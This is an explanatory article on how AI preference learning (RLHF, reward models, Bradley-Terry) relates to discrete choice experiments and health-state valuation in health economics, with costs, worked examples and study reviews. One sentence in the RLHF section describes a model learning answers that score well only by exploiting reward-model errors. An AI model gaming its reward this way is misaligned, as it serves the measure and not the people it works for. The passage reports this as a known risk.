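# Eliciting human value judgments when feedback is scarce: what AI preference learning can take from health economics

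## Why is human judgment scarce in AI training, and what does health economics have to do with it?

Elicitation is the practice of asking people structured questions to infer what they value and how much. Health economists use it to learn how patients and members of the public weigh survival, pain, risk and cost, because someone has to decide which treatments a health service pays for. AI developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by showing people two answers from a model and asking which is better. The two fields developed separately, but they use the same equation, which is older than either use, and they share a practical problem. Careful answers take time and money, so analysts have to quantify people's values from a limited number of answers.

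### Training a model on people's choices

A language model is first trained to predict text in a large corpus. This teaches it grammar and many facts, but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain step by step for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

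Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers that people wrote. They then sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask annotators to compare them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The training record of such a pairwise comparison contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

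The next step is to train a reward model, which scores answers. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. Finally, the original model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the same assumption about how people choose, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning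 for Economics*.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write them or mark them out of ten: people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He also explains where developers need human judgment. A computer can check a mathematical result or run a program against its tests, but there is no such check for which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, so the human effort goes to questions that have no agreed answer.

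### What one judgment costs

Published prices for ordinary comparisons differ by more than a factor of ten. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a very large preference dataset, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking an annotator ten seconds to five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained people together made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or something like 100,000 in total. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the labour cost alone at about $1.30 per comparison. That estimate is a crowdwork bill of at least $60,000, which Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022, divided by the number of samples it bought.

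Experts cost more than either of these prices. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Platforms such as Mercor place doctors and engineers in similar work. At that rate, a lawyer who spends five minutes on a pair costs about $33, some 25 times Banerjee and colleagues' figure, and 10,000 pairs cost about $333,000. Typical costs may well be lower, since an advertised rate is not an average wage.

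One judgment per pair is also seldom enough. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly available dataset, required three to five independent annotators for each sample, on conversations of up to 2,000 words. It kept the three annotations that agreed best and discarded the sample if even those were far apart, on the ground that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it suits contested values less well because the disagreement itself may be what researchers need to know about. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes another dataset, MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. That makes nearly 42,000 judgments from 227 people. Money does not always solve the supply problem either. Lambert puts a typical data contract at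 around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor settle what they want. He also describes vendors as short of supply and partial to buyers with big budgets and well-known names.

An obvious way to deal with scarce human judgment is to have a language model do the judging. Banerjee and colleagues priced synthetic comparisons at one to two cents each and trained models on human and synthetic data bought with equal budgets. At every budget up to $1,000, which buys 769 human comparisons, the synthetic data did as well as the human data or better. At $13,000, the human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of three models, but on summarisation for none.

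This is strong evidence for a developer who wants a better assistant on a small budget, though a language model also judged which trained assistant had done better. Its judgments matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters matched each other, but that check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and the judging model may favour the same kinds of answers as the labelling model. Rawat points out a deeper limit, which is that once a model does the labelling, the preferences no longer trace back to any sample of people. A developer who wants to know what nurses or patients find acceptable still has to ask some of them. In the Skywork project, human effort accounted for only a couple of percent of the final training pool but produced most of the gain in performance, so cheap model labels seem to make human labels fewer but more important.

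### From noisy choices to scores

People who see the same question twice do not always answer it the same way, and two people often disagree. Economists handle this with the random utility model. Utility is a number standing for how much a person values an option; in AI training the corresponding number is called reward, an equivalence that Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a Stanford lecture, spells out for students of machine learning. The model splits utility in two:

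U_A = u_A + e_A  and  U_B = u_B + e_B

Here u is the systematic part, which the analyst wants to estimate, and e is an error that takes in everything the analyst does not observe, such as a passing mood, a misread line or a private taste. The person chooses A whenever U_A exceeds U_B, which happens when e_B − e_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. How often that occurs depends on how the errors vary. If each one independently follows a Gumbel distribution (a hump with a longer tail to the right), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the chance of choosing A has a simple form:

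P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The formula gives a probability of 50% when the scores are equal. For a gap of 1, exp(−1) is 0.368 and the probability is 1/1.368, or 73%. For a gap of 2, exp(−2) is 0.135 and the probability is 88%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the probability gets closer to 100%.

The 73% can be read in two ways. Koyejo introduces utility through one person's repeated choices, so the figure describes someone who wavers. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the choice probability is for a person drawn at random from a population, so 73 out of 100 people might firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. The equation is the same in both cases, and a dataset with one answer per pair cannot show which reading is right. The difference matters a good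 deal for contested moral questions, though hardly at all for questions of taste.

### One equation under two names

Machine-learning researchers know this formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each competitor a positive "playing strength" and set the chance of winning equal to one's share of the combined strength. Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. If g_A and g_B are the strengths, then

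P(A over B) = g_A / (g_A + g_B)

Writing each strength as exp(u) turns the right-hand side into exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(u_A) gives the logistic formula above.

In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden used random utility to derive a model of choice among any number of options. In this logit model, the probability of choosing an option is exp(u) for that option divided by the sum of exp(u) over all options. With two options, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, which is why Rawat calls the reward model's formula a binary logit. McFadden used such models to forecast demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built, and he won a Nobel prize in 2000 for his work on discrete choice.

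A reward model replaces u with its own score for each answer. Training adjusts these scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual winner. If the winner scored 2 points higher than the other answer, the model gave it an 88% chance of winning and the loss is 0.13. If it scored 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

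### What comparisons leave open

The equation uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% preference for the first option, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so analysts fix the level by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero.

AI training data leave more undetermined than this, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Fang and colleagues note that a single ranking requires a chain of comparisons linking all the items, and no such chain links answers to different prompts. The rewards for each prompt can therefore be shifted by a different constant without changing the comparisons. Rawat gives a small example in which an operator either keeps or replaces an engine. At low mileage the true rewards are 1.00 for keeping and −0.50 for replacing, and direct preference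 optimisation recovers 0.24 and −1.26. At high mileage the true values are 0.20 and −0.50, and the method recovers 0.30 and −0.40. It gets the gaps between keeping and replacing right, at 1.5 and 0.7, but its values are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage.

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change which answers the optimisation step favours, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as a grade. A trained network can score answers to two unrelated questions, but the comparisons do not determine how those scores should relate. They also do not determine what score makes an answer acceptable, because a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are dreadful.

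The unit of measurement is also not fixed. If we multiply the gap by a factor s, the exponent becomes −s(u_A − u_B), and a gap of 2 with s = 0.5 predicts the same 73% as a gap of 1 with s = 1. Health economists call s the scale parameter. It describes how consistently people choose, rather than what they prefer. Attentive annotators with mild preferences can therefore produce the same choice data as inattentive annotators with strong preferences.

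Ten options make 45 pairs, and the model describes all 45 probabilities with nine free numbers. It can do this only because it assumes that one consistent order lies behind the choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

### Values without prices

Economists can learn how much people value most goods from what they buy. This mostly doesn't work for health care, because in many countries insurers or taxpayers pay much of the bill, doctors influence the choice of treatment, and people can't buy a year without pain directly. A health service with a fixed budget still gives something up whenever it funds a treatment, so it has to compare a cancer drug that adds some months of life with a hip replacement that adds none but lets people walk.

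Many agencies make the comparison in quality-adjusted life years. They multiply time by a weight, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0, so ten years in a state with a weight of 0.7 count as seven. Health economists get the weight by asking people, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten in the poorer state. The answer is a stated preference, which means it comes from hypothetical questions rather than real behaviour. Koyejo points out that real choices are probably more accurate, since people may respond badly to simulated ones, but that the record of real choices may not cover the options the analyst cares about. For example, there are no real choices to study for a drug that nobody has taken yet.

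AI developers are in much the same position. People pay for chatbots, but a subscription covers everything the chatbot does, so a well-hedged medical answer has no separate price. Health economists, however, can fix full health at 1 and death at 0, which sets both the level and the unit of their scale. Comparisons alone leave both open, and reward scores have no agreed equivalent of either anchor.

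### Short lists and free text

The largest difference is what people look at when they choose. In a discrete choice experiment, the choice survey health economists usually use, each option is a short list of attributes, such as the risk of side effects, each at a stated level, such as 5%. The systematic utility is typically a weighted sum over these attributes. The researcher chose each attribute and varied its level on purpose, so each weight belongs to a named attribute and can be interpreted.

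A person annotating answers for AI training compares two pieces of prose. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, the same method used for a simple choice survey. But the features are the language model's internal numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Nobody chose them or varied them one at a time, and most have no name. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, fewer than GPT-3 has features. A choice survey with a dozen weights is much easier to estimate, though these counts exaggerate the difficulty for the reward model, because pretraining has already organised the features and the model does not learn each weight from scratch.

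The annotator has to give a single verdict covering accuracy, tone, format, length and any other differences between the two answers. Lambert complains that the reward model reduces all of this to one number, which developers then optimise hard.

One advantage of free text is that annotators read what a user would read, whereas an attribute list contains only what the researcher thought to include. A respondent cannot object to a condescending tone if the list doesn't mention tone. MultiPref partly combines the two approaches by recording separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside the overall choice. These labels identify some of the reasons for the choice, but annotators apply them to finished texts, in which truthfulness and length may vary together.

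## How does a discrete choice experiment turn a few choices into weights?

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), researchers infer from people's choices how much weight each attribute carried. Economists first ran such experiments to test theory. Bliemer and Rose (2021) trace them to Thurstone, who in 1931 looked for evidence of indifference curves, the sets of options that a person likes equally well. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DCE is now the most common way to measure what patients, professionals and the public prefer in health care. Researchers do much of the work before anyone answers a question.

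### Attributes and levels

Researchers first find out what people care about by reading earlier studies and holding interviews or focus groups. They then cut the list down to what a person can take in at a glance. The model can estimate weights only for what is on the list, and an omission can distort those weights. For example, if patients worry about fatigue but the list leaves it out, some will guess that the more effective drug is also more tiring and choose it less often. The analyst will then underestimate how much they value effectiveness.

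The draft guideline *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* encourages researchers to involve patients in selecting attributes. It warns that leaving out a relevant attribute can make the results less useful, while including irrelevant ones only adds to the burden on respondents. An international council of drug regulators and companies endorsed the draft in November 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put it out for comment.

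Each attribute then needs levels, which should span the values the treatment might plausibly have. A weight estimated from side-effect risks between 2% and 10% is a poor guide to a risk of 30%, and the draft generally advises against extrapolating beyond the levels people saw. It also advises against labels such as "good" or "bad" for a level. People may ignore an attribute whose levels are nearly the same, while one extreme level can determine every choice.

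### A fraction of the possible questions

Even a short list of attributes produces far more pairs of options than anyone could judge. *Eliciting Preferences for the Uptake of Smoking Cessation Apps* describes an experiment with three attributes that have three levels each and two that have four. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible apps and 93,096 possible pairs.

Researchers therefore show only a fraction of them. An orthogonal design keeps the attributes uncorrelated so that, for example, effectiveness isn't always high when risk is high. A D-efficient design uses provisional weights to pick the tasks that should give the most precise estimates. With either design, a small fraction is usually enough to estimate a separate weight for each attribute. To learn whether people mind a risk more when the benefit is small, researchers usually have to plan for that interaction when they choose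 the tasks.

The fraction often still has too many tasks for one person, so researchers split it into blocks and randomly assign each respondent to one. *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health* quotes a design with 72 tasks in six blocks of 12. The pooled answers cover the whole set, and random assignment makes the people in different blocks alike on average. Of the 18 studies reviewed in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, 12 used blocks and 13 gave each respondent 10 to 14 tasks.

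Researchers then test the draft twice. In a pretest, a few people work through it aloud, and the researchers rewrite whatever participants misunderstand. In a pilot, a larger group takes the survey under real conditions, which exposes display faults and high dropout. The pilot answers can also supply provisional weights for the final design. *Examining national health insurance fund members’ preferences and trade-offs*, a study of outpatient clinics in Kenya, piloted an orthogonal design, estimated weights from the answers and used those weights to build a D-efficient design.

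Most people who are sent the survey never finish it. In one study that Ride and colleagues cite, researchers emailed 43,000 people; 5,308 opened the survey and 4,008 completed it. The researchers then excluded 39 who had taken less than three minutes. The weights therefore come from 9% of the people invited, who may not share the population's preferences even if they match it in age and sex.

### Inside a choice task

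The Kenyan survey asked members of the national insurance fund to choose between two clinics. In its sample task, neither clinic always had drugs in stock. Clinic A was one kilometre away and always clean, with an hour's wait, but its staff were harsh and abusive. Clinic B was five kilometres away and not always clean, with a three-hour wait, but its staff were respectful. Anyone who picks B accepts a longer trip, a longer wait and a clinic that is sometimes not clean in exchange for respectful staff.

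Drug supply is the same in both clinics, so it cannot affect the choice. Researchers often build in such overlap on purpose. It gives people less to compare, and it lets the analyst learn what else matters to someone who would otherwise always pick the clinic with more drugs. In the 72-task design, three attributes overlapped, partly to avoid pairs in which one option is better in every respect. Those pairs can help to check attention, but they reveal almost nothing about trade-offs. The drawback of overlap is that a task provides no information about the weight of any attribute it holds equal.

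An opt-out lets people answer "neither". It suits things people can decline to do in real life, such as downloading an app. In *Stated preferences of adolescents and young adults for sexual and reproductive health*, a review of African research, 11 studies had an opt-out. The others forced a choice, so their data could not show whether young people would accept any of the services. The Kenyan researchers did not offer an opt-out because fund members have to choose a clinic before they can get care.

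Opt-outs also have statistical drawbacks. Answering "neither" doesn't reveal which of the two options a person prefers, and tired respondents can use it to avoid a hard decision. *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments* rates studies against a checklist from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, and describes opt-outs as discouraged because they may affect the estimates. That seems too strict as a general rule, since researchers forecasting uptake need to know how many people would decline. Some researchers first offer A, B or neither, then ask anyone who chose neither which of the two they would take if they had to.

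People tend to answer less consistently while they are learning the layout, and an online survey has no interviewer to ask. Researchers can start with a practice task and leave that answer out of the analysis. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance recommends a tutorial and a quiz before the real questions whenever people take a survey on their own.

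### From choices to weights

Suppose an analyst already knows the weights for a choice between two treatments: 0.05 per percentage point of effectiveness, −0.10 per percentage point of side-effect risk, and −0.02 per week of waiting. Option A works for 70% of patients, has a 10% risk and a wait of 4 weeks. Option B works for 60%, has a 2% risk and a wait of 10 weeks. Their scores are

A: 0.05 × 70 − 0.10 × 10 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.50 − 1.00 − 0.08 = 2.42

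B: 0.05 × 60 − 0.10 × 2 − 0.02 × 10 = 3.00 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 2.60

B's score is 0.18 higher, which the logistic formula converts into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.18)), so people choose B about 54% of the time.

In practice the analyst has the percentages and wants the weights. One task cannot supply them, because countless combinations of three weights produce a gap of 0.18. Two more tasks are enough, if each holds one attribute equal:

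| Task | Effectiveness (A, B) | Risk (A, B) | Wait in weeks (A, B) | Share choosing B | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, 60% | 10%, 2% | 4, 10 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 70%, 60% | 10%, 2% | 4, 4 | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 70%, 70% | 10%, 2% | 4, 10 | 66.4% | 0.68 |

The implied gap is the logarithm of the odds, which for task 1 is ln(54.5/45.5) = 0.18. Task 2 removes B's six extra weeks of waiting and the gap grows by 0.12, so each week lowers an option's value by 0.02. Task 3 instead removes B's ten-point shortfall in effectiveness and the gap grows by 0.50, to 0.68, so each point of effectiveness is worth 0.05. In task 3, B still has eight points less risk and six more weeks of waiting. The wait lowers B's value by 0.12, so the lower risk must be worth 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80, or 0.10 per point.

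Real shares are much noisier than this. If a different group of 100 people answered each task, the difference of 0.12 that determines the weight for waiting would have a standard error of nearly 0.3, more than twice its size. Researchers therefore use more tasks, more people and larger differences between the options, and fit one model to all the answers, as developers do when they fit a reward model.

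The standard model is McFadden's logit, which health economists call multinomial or conditional logit. The model treats an opt-out as one more option, whose score is a constant. If that constant is 2.00 in task 1, the model predicts that 35% will choose A, 42% B and 23% neither. The smoking-app study includes such a constant, and another for the first app in each pair, which can capture a tendency to choose whichever app comes first.

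Under this model, adding the opt-out doesn't change the odds of choosing A over B, and neither would adding any other option. That is hard to believe if the new option is nearly a copy of B, since it should then take most of its support from B. The analyst also has to decide how the levels enter the score, which *What Can Discrete-Choice Experiments Tell Us about Patient Preferences?* covers in a tutorial. Using the same weight for every percentage point of risk assumes that going from 2% to 3% is as bad as going from 9% to 10%. Using a separate weight for each level avoids this assumption but needs more data.

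### Why the ratio is the result

In the example, one point of risk is worth two points of effectiveness (0.10 / 0.05 = 2) or five weeks of waiting. A decision-maker can use these numbers directly. B stays the favourite until its risk rises by 1.8 points, from 2% to 3.8%, or A's effectiveness rises by 3.6 points, to 73.6%.

The raw weight of −0.10 is much less useful, because it also depends on the scale parameter. If a second sample had the same values but answered more carefully, so that every weight doubled, the gap in task 1 would become 0.36 and B's share would rise to 59%. Comparing raw weights would then wrongly suggest that the second group dislikes side effects twice as much, when both groups would give up two points of effectiveness to avoid one point of risk. The scale multiplies every weight, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another.

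Ratios can still mislead. If people barely care about the attribute in the denominator, its weight is close to zero and the ratio can vary widely from sample to sample. A single ratio is also misleading if an extra point counts more in some parts of the range than in others.

Papers often also report each attribute's "relative importance", which is the difference in utility between its best and worst levels divided by the sum of these differences over all attributes. This cancels the scale too, but the result depends on the levels the researchers chose. With effectiveness from 50% to 80%, risk from 2% to 12% and waits from 2 to 12 weeks, the differences are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, so effectiveness comes first with 56% of the total. If preferences stay the same but the researchers extend the risk range to 22%, risk comes first with 54%.

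In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 DCEs and used this measure to rank attributes within each study, not to compare sizes across studies. Performance, especially effectiveness, most often ranked first. Studies frequently included the format of an AI system's output as an attribute, and it often ranked last. These rankings may partly reflect how widely each team varied the attribute levels.

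### Letting people differ

The multinomial logit gives everyone the same weights. Suppose instead that half the respondents ignore risk and the other half give it a weight of −0.20 per point. In task 1, 35% of the first group and 73% of the second choose B. The overall share is 54%, almost the same as it would be with a uniform weight of −0.10, so it doesn't show the split, but repeated answers from the same people do. Over eight tasks like this one, less than 1% of people would choose B every time if everyone had the same weights, compared with about 4% if there were two groups.

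In a mixed logit, the analyst assumes that the weights follow a distribution across the population, often a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of one person's series of answers is an average over all the weights that person might have, which the software approximates with random draws. Because similar options now tend to appeal to the same people, the model also relaxes the fixed odds of the multinomial logit. The analyst still has to assume the shape of the curve, and a bell curve for the risk weight always includes a few people who like side effects and fits a population of two opposed camps badly.

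A latent class model works better when the population is split into camps. It divides the population into a handful of classes, each with its own weights, and estimates the probability that a given respondent belongs to each class. Analysts usually choose the number of classes with a statistic that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The classes are easy to describe to a policymaker, but they may oversimplify preferences that vary smoothly.

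Some researchers want weights for each individual, but ten answers are too few to determine a dozen weights. If a woman faces three tasks like task 1 and chooses B every time, the aversion to risk that best fits her answers alone is infinite, because a stronger aversion always makes those choices more probable. Using answers from the rest of the sample makes a finite estimate possible. If half the population ignores risk and half has a weight of −0.20, she starts with a 50% chance of being in the second group. Her three choices raise this to 0.73³ / (0.73³ + 0.35³), or 90%, which puts her expected weight at −0.18.

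Hierarchical Bayes models apply the same logic to continuous distributions, and estimate the population and the individuals together. Suppose the population's risk weight averages −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one man's answers alone give an estimate of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives a combined estimate of −0.14. With 16 times as many answers, his standard error would fall to 0.025 and the combined estimate would move to −0.26. The fewer questions a person answers, the more his estimate reflects everyone else. That improves predictions on average but serves people with unusual values poorly. Five of the 28 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a hierarchical Bayes model.

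### An experiment on sharing health data

Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data*, studied when people in the UK, Norway, Iceland and Sweden would accept the reuse of their health information. They first reviewed the literature, ran 14 focus groups in three of the countries, and had participants rank the candidate factors. Outside experts commented on the wording, and eight people thought aloud as they worked through a draft. The team settled the list at a two-day workshop.

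Five attributes varied from task to task: who had collected the data (a technology company, a research project or the person's own health care provider); which of four kinds of organisation would receive them; which of four purposes they would serve, from policy research to marketing; what the person would be told or asked (nothing, informed only, informed with a chance to opt out, or asked for consent); and what a committee would review (nothing, the transfer alone, or both the transfer and the later use). This gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 576 possible situations. Respondents saw one situation at a time and accepted or rejected it, since people don't shop around for data-sharing arrangements.

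The researchers based the pilot on their best guesses at the weights, using a Bayesian D-efficient design, which allows for uncertainty in those guesses. They tried it on 50 people in each country and used the estimates to design the final version, which had 32 tasks in four blocks of eight. Each respondent judged 16 tasks, eight for each of two types of health information. Before starting, everyone read an explanation of the attributes and saw a worked example.

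The survey ran online from August to November 2020. Most participants received €1.50, while those in Iceland entered a draw for vouchers. The researchers analysed answers from 1,967 (38%) of the 5,199 people who responded.

They first fitted a logit model for each country and tested whether the samples differed in scale, then pooled the data in a latent class model. Each class had 14 numbers: a constant for rejecting and 13 weights for the levels. The weights within an attribute sum to zero, so the four levels of the information attribute need only three estimates, and the fourth weight is minus their sum. The best model had four classes, containing 27%, 32%, 23% and 18% of respondents.

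Respondents cared most about whether people would learn about the data sharing. They preferred a chance to opt out over a request for consent, even though consent might seem the stronger protection. Respondents in different countries differed in how much they valued a review and which purposes they approved of. Predicted acceptance ranged from 14% for the least popular combination of levels to 85% for the most popular. This range suggests that rules about information and review could change many people's minds about sharing the same data. However, the analysis left out 62% of the questionnaires, and the people who filled them in may have answered differently.

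### Current practice and standards

Nouwens and colleagues identified 2,663 papers and found 1,279 from 2018 to 2023 that met their criteria. Most of the recent experiments ran online, the number of publications from Asia and Africa had grown substantially, and both designs and statistical models had become more advanced. They complain that authors too often leave out details of their experimental designs and of their validity tests, which check whether respondents answer attentively and consistently.

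The blog Healthcare Economist summarises a review by Soekhai and colleagues of discrete choice experiments up to 2017. The median sample was 401 people, 82% of experiments had four to seven attributes, and 83% offered two options per question. Mixed logit and multinomial logit were each used in 39% of experiments.

A second recent review, *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics* by Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues, identified 1,560 papers from 2018 to 2024 and points to the same weakness in reporting. In its preliminary results, most studies used a D-efficient design, but most of those did not report the provisional weights or the utility function behind it. This omission is serious because such a design is efficient only if the provisional weights are roughly right. Fewer studies than in earlier reviews used interviews or other qualitative methods to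 choose attributes, even though better statistics cannot make up for a missing attribute.

Three sets of standards address these failings. One of them, the ISPOR checklist, covers how a study is conducted. As applied in *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments*, it requires a well-defined question, evidence for the attributes, a justified number of attributes and profiles, an evaluated design, and a way to check that respondents understood the task. The HIV studies did well on the early items, but few checked comprehension.

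DIRECT, the checklist by Ride and colleagues, has 26 items on what a paper should report, from the purpose of the study to its results. Authors should state, for example, which effects the design can identify, whether they randomised the order of tasks, and whom they removed from the data and why. The checklist doesn't require them to randomise or remove anyone, so a weak experiment can still score well. When Zhang and colleagues applied DIRECT to 27 papers on AI in health care, the average paper met 84% of the items, but only 10 papers reported which effects the design could identify and only 14 reported randomisation.

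The FDA is more concerned with whether a study can inform a decision. Its *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) replaced guidance from 2016. The new guidance is not binding, and device makers can choose whether to submit preference data. *FDA Finalizes Updated Guidance on Patient Preference Information* (The FDA Group, 2026) lists 12 qualities that the agency considers, including a sample that represents the intended users, attention to how preferences vary, tests of logical consistency, and confidence intervals.

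The FDA pays particular attention to which attributes a preference study includes. According to Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, the agency may rely little on a study that omits a key benefit or risk, and a study meant for its use should leave out cost because cost is irrelevant to the agency's decisions. Many health economists, however, include cost so that they can calculate people's willingness to pay by dividing the other weights by the weight on cost.

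FDA's text of the E22 draft says that researchers who remove respondents after quality checks should also present results for the full sample, so that readers can see how much the removals changed the results. In the health-data study, comparing results from the 1,967 retained questionnaires with those from all 5,199 would show whether the preference for opting out over consent depends on which respondents were kept.

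## Should people be asked for choices, rankings, ratings or trade-offs?

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly, or whether either is any good. In a rating, the person places an option on a scale. In a ranking, they put several options in order, and in a trade-off question, they say how much of one thing they would give up to get another. Health economists have used several of these formats to value the same illnesses and got different answers, for reasons they can partly explain.

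### Ratings on a line

The quickest method is the visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how good a state of health is, usually from 0 to 100. Suppose a woman puts asthma at 75, full health at 95 and being dead at 15. Weights for quality-adjusted life years are set at 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, so the analyst needs her marks for both to convert the 75 into a weight. Asthma's weight is (75 − 15) / (95 − 15) = 0.75.

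Åström, Thet Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, reviewed 308 studies. The most common end labels, used in 38% of the studies, were the worst and best imaginable health, while about 22% used a scale from dead to perfect health. The meaning of "worst imaginable" depends on what the respondent imagines, and many respondents don't think about it. McPhail, Beller and Haines (2010), in *Reference bias*, asked 151 older hospital patients in Brisbane to rate their own health. About half had not considered what the best imaginable health might be, and 85 had not considered the worst. The patients then read short descriptions of extremely good and extremely poor health and rated themselves again. Within minutes, 79 patients had raised their ratings by at least 5 points and 27 had lowered theirs by at least 5. The study had no comparison group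 that rated itself twice without reading the descriptions, so part of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, but inconsistency alone would not easily produce the average rise of 4.5 points.

Ratings also shift with the other items being rated. In *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales* (2006), 112 people placed cards describing health states along a 20-centimetre scale, and the values changed significantly with the set of cards. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary of this work, a moderate state scored lower among mild states and higher among severe ones. Changing the bottom label or removing the scale's markings made no detectable difference.

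People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, according to *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*. Someone who never marks the top or bottom tenth of the line makes mild problems look worse than they are and terrible ones look better. On a five-star scale, someone with the same habit would use only two, three or four stars. In *Individual differences in the use of the response scale*, Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007) had 212 respondents value the same six states by three methods, and concluded that differences in how people use the response scale affect the values they give.

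The visual analogue scale remains popular because it is cheap, fast and easy to understand. Many economists distrust it because respondents give up nothing by moving a mark. However, Parkin and Devlin (2006), in *Is there a case for using visual analogue scale valuations in cost-utility analysis?*, describe its theoretical inferiority as a widely repeated assertion that needs examining.

### Giving up certainty or time

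In a standard gamble, people choose between living with an illness for certain and taking a treatment that might kill them. Suppose a man can have ten years with asthma, or a treatment that gives him ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise immediate death. The interviewer varies p until the man can't decide between the two, say at p = 0.90. If full health scores 1 and death scores 0, the gamble is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so asthma also scores 0.90.

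In a time trade-off (TTO), he gives up years instead. If he judges 8 years in full health equal to 10 years with asthma, and full health has a weight of 1, then asthma has a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. The interviewer again has to start with an offer and adjust it. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, point out that this first offer is arbitrary and may pull the answer towards it.

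Some people consider certain health states worse than being dead, so they would prefer even zero years in full health to living in them. In these cases, interviewers add ten healthy years before the bad ones. Suppose someone thinks that ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state are only as good as six healthy years. The ten bad years cancel out the value of four healthy ones, so the state's weight is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4.

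The same person will often value life with asthma at 0.90 in a standard gamble and 0.80 in a time trade-off. Standard gamble values are systematically higher. The traditional explanation is that people discount the future, caring less about later years than about earlier ones. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, ten years are worth 8.03 times as much as the first year, and eight years are worth 6.73 times as much. The value of life with asthma should then be 6.73 / 8.03 = 0.84. The simple formula gives 0.80, which is too low, because it treats all years alike. Discounting doesn't bias the gamble in this way because both of its non-fatal outcomes last ten years.

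### Bleichrodt's explanation

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, argued that discounting cannot be the whole explanation. Several studies had found that the time trade-off described people's preferences better than the gamble did. Discounting alone could not produce that result, because the time trade-off assumes more than the gamble. Bleichrodt added three other distortions to the explanation.

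Probability weighting is one source of bias in the standard gamble. People tend to overweight probabilities below about 0.35 and underweight those above it, and most standard gamble answers are well above it. In Bleichrodt's example, a person is indifferent between the illness and the gamble at a probability of 0.70, but treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%. The true weight of the illness is therefore 0.55, and the gamble overstates it as 0.70.

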